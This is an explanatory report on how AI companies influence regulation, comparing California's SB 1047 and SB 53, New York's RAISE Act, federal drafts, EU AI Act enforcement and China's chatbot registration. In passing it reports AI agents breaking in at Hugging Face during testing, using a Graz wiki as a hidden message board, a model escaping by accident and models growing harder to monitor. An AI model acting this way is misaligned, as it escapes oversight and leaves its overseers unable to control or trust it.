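For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who worked on AI policy how the industry was trying to influence the rules. Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example is arguing that regulation would lose the United States an "arms race" with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence through academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten, and companies withholding information or releasing only what suited them came up in nine. Influence through the press came up in seven, as did influence through the status of technical experts and famous executives.

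One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Only one interview mentioned Wagner's problem of too much information.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry mattered little "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

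Interviews show what informed people believe, which may differ from what changed a policy. Wei and colleagues found some of their experts through personal referrals and left out anyone then working for a model developer. They also showed people a list of channels of influence before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the largest fights over state laws and before AI companies spent large sums on elections. Experts named donations and gifts as important in only four interviews.

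AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorts the industry's methods into categories and draws lessons from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, including binding rules for contacts between officials and industry. The categories help investigators know where to look, but they do not show which attempts at influence worked. Influence is easier to trace in public comments on proposed rules, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how these comments bring evidence to regulators. In an older study of public comments, Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with more than 30 American rules. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. Nobody can yet repeat that test for federal rules on frontier AI, because no agency has proposed one for comment.

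### Lobbying and election money

Public Citizen counted 120 per cent more federal lobbyists working on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Federal filings show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but that figure covers every subject it lobbies on. The filings leave out a lot of contact with officials, because an executive who only occasionally calls a president does not have to register as a lobbyist.

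Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Most came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Meta put a reported $65 million into its own groups, which focused on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

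Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. One early advertisement attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, not his AI bill. Such a campaign can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, whether or not its target wins, because they can see that they may be attacked too.

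The industry's spending did not secure it a friendly Congress in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is little evidence of how much either side's spending achieved.

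### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the clearest example of how a bill can lose provisions before it becomes law. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
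| Testing | Test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report the results for new models |
| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
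| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53's duties, by contrast, fall on developers.

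SB 1047 allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine could be up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million, and these limits rose with the size of the model. In the earlier invented example, where each day of delay costs a developer $10 million, SB 53's maximum fine equals the cost of less than two and a half hours of delay.

Wiener had removed some of SB 1047's original provisions before the veto, partly at Anthropic's request. In July 2024 the company wrote that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a disaster, rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and it objected to a new state office for frontier models. Wiener dropped the office and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably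 outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it sorted models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. Size thresholds do have this weakness, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so the objection cannot fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. He had also asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed the approach their report recommended.

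An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill the same month. Its post *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025) warned that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and praised it for "creating a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed comparable federal or European agreements.

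However, unlike the federal review, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This gives the state at least some information about internal deployment, though it comes from the developers.

### How California's law works in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check their claims. California's early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritize, will determine how much officials learn.

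Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies writing that they "may consider" pausing development, and it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider something. California could reduce this problem by requiring more detail, but the fine for a weak framework would still be small.

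Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Strengthening outside evaluation would restore part of what legislators removed in 2025.

The Carnegie report also illustrates how few experts stay outside the industry. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that advised Newsom and is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor went to the California office that receives the incident reports. These later jobs do not show that anyone slanted their advice, and Cuéllar's group recommended more disclosure than most of the industry had volunteered. But a state that wants independent advice on a frontier AI law has few experts to choose from, and developers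 can hire them.

### New York and the fight over state laws

New York's RAISE Act lost many of the same provisions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. After heavy lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

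The industry's allies in Washington have tried to stop states from legislating on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to recommend a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the companies still need Congress to pass such a law.

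States have continued to go further. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagrees with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

### The federal drafts

Three federal proposals appeared in June 2026, two of them from developers. OpenAI published a blueprint for turning recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, which *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* considered the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. The two representatives introduced a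 bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

In June, Anthropic also published a proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would make the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks and engage outside evaluators. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and described it as a translation of the framework into legal language, but the draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

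| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who meet published standards, perhaps with licences and government ratings | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays | Suggests government money or a common industry fund | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
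| How the government blocks a model | Several options, with or without going to court first | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which owes no deference to it or to the evaluators |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, with exceptions such as child safety |

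The draft's rule on fees would not have prevented the problem that ruined credit ratings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the rule requires that payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This forbids a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the next year. Anthropic had warned about this practice in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and had suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete under the draft to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

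Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met that test. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to weigh the harm to a model's developer and users from blocking it, but not the harm of leaving it available. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape control, but sees it as the work of a company that wants protection from a government that has already targeted it.

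Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted and that the draft's risk threshold came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that officials facing a possible catastrophe must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the government might know little about the model beyond what it had heard from an evaluator the developer chose.

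Anthropic's own framework had mentioned a compromise, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period.

Anthropic promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In December, Dario Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

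By then Amodei had asked for much more. On 30 November he published five proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals' unfriendly reception. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called Anthropic's lobbying a year earlier.

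Congress has passed none of these proposals. Participants in bipartisan Senate talks disagreed over how far a bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House lunch, senators blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory.

### Do leading developers want rules that burden their rivals?

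Like Sacks, Noah (2026) suspects entry-barrier capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The evidence for the charge is that Anthropic has lobbied for rules resembling its existing practices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such rules because they cost those companies little and force competitors to match them.

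One way to test the accusation is to look at which developers a bill's thresholds cover, since a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would want the rules to apply to them. In October Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft treated anything trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

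A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is no longer high. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a thousand such chips would reach 10²⁵ in about 290 days for roughly $14 million, which many startups could afford. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point in 2025, so its 2026 proposal lowered the threshold tenfold.

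But Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that meet its computing power test and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft bill kept that second condition, as Anthropic's description of it implies, a startup with a $14 million model would be exempt. LawAI recommends this kind of combination in its comments on California's draft frontier AI report, with computing power as a first filter and exemptions to correct it.

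The exemption makes it hard to argue that Anthropic is trying to keep startups out of the market, but it does not protect medium-sized rivals. Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluations and reports cost each covered company $20 million a year. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay over 3 per cent of it, while one with $60 billion would pay about 0.03 per cent. Sacks's "eventually" is also partly justified, because more companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows.

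Amodei's waiting period is harder to classify. If only the developer with the strongest model has to wait, its rivals gain time to catch up, but if every developer must wait at each step, their ranking stays much the same, which benefits whoever is ahead.

The best reply to the accusation is that the leading developers disagree about what rules they want. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of a central AI regulator, still finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. Anthropic's October draft is also evidence against the accusation, because it would have made the government's power to block a model weaker than its critics wanted. That looks more like an attempt at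 corrosive capture, though it has not succeeded so far.

Proving entry-barrier capture would require evidence that a rule in force had kept out or weakened competitors without a matching gain in safety, and that its supporters had intended this. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so there has been little time to observe its effects on competitors. Internal messages in which a developer discussed how a rule would burden its rivals would be much stronger evidence than its public support for the rule.

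### Are companies and investors preventing rules?

There is more evidence of corrosive capture, since industry plainly tried to weaken rules and several became weaker. Companies and investors openly opposed SB 1047 and funded Leading the Future to fight state regulation. California and New York both dropped bans on risky releases, and California also dropped audits. The reported calls to Trump in May 2026 came just before he postponed a stronger order on model testing.

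Opponents of these laws reply that a company can fight a bill because the bill is bad. Fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow, and a duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk is hard to apply when there is no agreed way to measure it. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed SB 1047. The industry has also lost important fights. It failed to stop SB 53, and 99 senators voted to remove the ban on state laws.

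That reply shows that the companies do not control legislation, but the accusation does not require control. Carpenter and Moss ask whether the industry's action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change in policy. The best-documented case in California is Anthropic's letter of July 2024, because Wiener's amendments followed it closely and he acknowledged the company's influence. But Newsom vetoed the amended bill, so those changes never became policy. The industry's lobbying for a veto is public, but its effect on Newsom's decision is not publicly known.

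Most versions of the charge also leave out the public-interest standard. SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026 and might have exposed the weak controls behind that summer's break-ins. But auditors might have checked only for risks of the mass casualties and enormous losses that the bill addressed, which the break-ins did not cause.

In 2025 White House lawyers gave Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some holdings. That November The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Trump's December order on state AI laws made Sacks one of two officials responsible for recommending a federal law to override them. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost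 him money.

His positions are consistent with his investments. He objects most to rules that would apply to startups. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But he might hold the same positions if he owned no shares, because many venture capitalists sincerely believe that regulation harms startups. Cultural capture would lead him to give the same advice without any corrupt motive. Trump also wanted light regulation, so another adviser might have recommended the same law.

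A better test would compare what Sacks recommended before and after he sold particular holdings, or examine what he recommended when his investments and his general opinions favored different policies. That would require dated records of his sales and advice, the names of the people who called Trump in May, and what they asked for. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committees will be able to subpoena many of those records.

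## Binding rules for AI models in the European Union and China

While Congress debates whether to require review of frontier models, the European Union and China already have laws that bind the companies offering AI models there. A developer can avoid these laws only by staying out of those markets. The EU lets a developer release a model without permission but gives officials strong powers to investigate it. China requires a company to pass tests and register before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

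### The developer's duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's draft bill. Under the AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

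- test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

The developer does all of this itself. Unlike a new drug, which the FDA must approve, a model needs no official approval before release. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Developers that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, but the full report may arrive up to 15 working days after release, when customers are already using the model.

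The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess risks from a model's development, and the mismatch became important after the break-ins of summer 2026.

### What the AI Office can demand

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers. The European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the last three and attach conditions to each.

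| Power | What the Commission may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The developer writes the answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Only if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
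| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a measure | The developer may reply first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials powers to evaluate models that go well beyond what CAISI can require. Officials may demand a model's source code, its weights, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train a model to pass them.

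The Commission chooses any outside experts. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto. Like the firms in Gujarat's new audits, it cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the model threatens serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a similar effect, but the conditions for using the European power are published. The Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention emergency orders, so a developer might challenge the first such order in court.

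The largest fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. In the earlier invented example, where each day of delay costs $10 million, a developer certain that the Commission would impose that fine would accept up to 60 days of delay to avoid it. If the developer thought the chance was only 5 per cent, it would accept up to three days. The Commission's power to withdraw a model puts all the model's European sales at risk, but it too works only if the developer expects the Commission to use it.

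Developers have some reason to doubt that. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office started with 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission wants 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

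On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the Office's supervision until then as "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Copyright rules apply to many more developers than the rules on systemic risk do, which partly explains why more companies received those questions. The Office has only 34 compliance staff to read all the replies.

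The break-ins tested the duty to report incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The Code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though OpenAI might dispute that using the wiki was one.

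On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already sent the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Office also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies might open that month or in January. The Commission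 said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not have a case. The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applies to testing, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's research exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, so it fits poorly with a model that got out by accident.

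### Who wrote the Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so its drafters strongly influenced what the Act's general duties mean in practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, divided into four working groups, to write it. They began in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, taking comments from about 1,000 companies, campaign groups and academics. Participants had two weeks to comment on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a deadline that is easier to meet for a company with a legal department than for a small charity.

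In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Developers attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few American companies privileged access as the final text approached. The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

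The opening statement of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) openly lists the developer workshops as a source of feedback, alongside the survey and working-group meetings. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that developers would have to follow the Code, and it promised to give the other participants minutes. The AI Act itself distinguishes between developers, whom the AI Office may invite to "participate" in drawing up a code, and campaigners and academics, who may "support the process". Some in the industry thought civil society had the advantage. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objects that members of civil society led the working groups.

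The clearest change between the drafts was in the risks that every developer must assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of optional risks. In a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the Act called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. The drafters answered that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for uses that violate people's rights (Gilbert + Tobin).

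The third draft also called for outside assessment of a model before release. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that this assessment covered only risks the developer itself had identified. A developer that did not identify discrimination as a risk would also avoid an outside check for it.

In the final text, every developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which partly restores what the third draft removed. The Code still calls for independent outside evaluators but exempts a developer that judges its model to be as safe as one already assessed, or that cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The developer initially makes both judgements and also selects the evaluator. Even so, the Code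 calls for more outside testing than California's SB 53.

Most leading developers signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. Signing also has a legal benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

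The charge of capture is stronger here than in most AI cases. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which provides a public-interest standard. The third draft departed from that standard, and the companies had lobbied for a narrower text. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google judged the final version better for Europe's economy than the early drafts. Benifei said that developers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

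But the drafters gave a reason for the change that does not depend on lobbying, and the shorter list kept the most catastrophic risks. The industry also did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a trade association's statement, still called the burden on developers disproportionate. Weak capture fairly describes the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights, if lobbying caused it, but fits the rest of the Code less well.

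### The Digital Omnibus

The Act also sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. These duties depend on what a system does, not on how powerful the underlying model is. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

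In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The delay was eventually set at 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 months for regulated products.

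The sequence fits corrosive capture, but companies were not the only ones who wanted more time. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and the American government was pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The Commission also argued that the bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were badly behind schedule, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing how officials would judge them. To show that lobbying mattered, a critic would need evidence that the delay was longer than the missing standards required, or that companies had helped delay the standards. The second possibility deserves investigation because many of the engineers on European standards committees work for the affected companies.

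The same companies asked for the same delay to the general-purpose rules at the same time, but the Code was nearly ready and those rules took effect on schedule. This suggests that the missing standards contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, though lobbyists may also have put more effort into the high-risk rules, which affect far more businesses.

### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech, runs the process. Officially, companies only file information, but they cannot lawfully launch such a service until the CAC accepts the filing.

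The company applies to the CAC's office in its province. It submits its own test results, details of its training data and a list of blocked keywords, and gives officials accounts to test the model. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to the national headquarters for a second review. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local officials were putting batches of questions to models, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee at one company in Hangzhou said the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had needed months of guesswork to pass.

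A technical document from February 2024 sets the pass marks for companies' own tests. It lists 31 risks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
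| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese politics or history at all.

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The questions that a model should refuse come from the first two groups. The 2024 document also advises companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software or biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test for any of these.

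The pass marks would be too lenient for such dangers anyway. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. A government may tolerate that rate for impolite remarks about its leaders, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent would be unacceptable.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and the total reached 346 three months later. Local offices had separately recorded 105 applications built on already registered models, which go through a simpler procedure. Compulsory approval has therefore not stopped Chinese companies from launching many products, though the total does not show how many submissions failed or how many products companies never submitted.

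Companies have a role in the Chinese system too. The technical document came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose members include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Their engineers know what is feasible, but membership also gives the companies a chance to favour tests that their own models can pass.

The Interim Measures became milder after a public consultation. The draft of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data and drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Officials responsible for economic growth also wanted a lighter rule, so the changes are weak evidence of capture.

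### What legal force adds

European law helps most when a company's voluntary answers are inadequate. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents fell short, the AI Office could demand more and threaten a fine for a misleading reply, whereas CAISI could only have asked again. The European powers also do not depend on a developer wanting government contracts. Developers can read in advance what officials may do to them and appeal to a court afterwards, protections that Anthropic had little of in June 2026.

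A legal duty does not guarantee independent evidence of compliance. European officials begin with tests that the developer ran on its own model. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the authority to make such checks, but it needs engineers as good as the developers' own to check several frontier developers at once. The FAA failed to understand MCAS even though it had far more authority over Boeing than the AI Office has over AI developers.

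The CAC depends less on the companies' goodwill, and they have little hope of replacing it with a more lenient examiner. But it answers to the Communist Party, which has its own interest in what chatbots say. An agency can be independent of the industry and still spend most of its effort protecting the government from criticism. That would not be regulatory capture, but it might not make the public any safer from a model that helps someone attack a power station.

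Both laws also focus on products offered to the public. China's measures exempt purely internal use, and the EU's research exemption may also cover models that are not yet on the market. If the Commission opens proceedings over the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably rely on that exemption, and the courts may have to decide whether the Act protects outsiders from a model that is still being tested.
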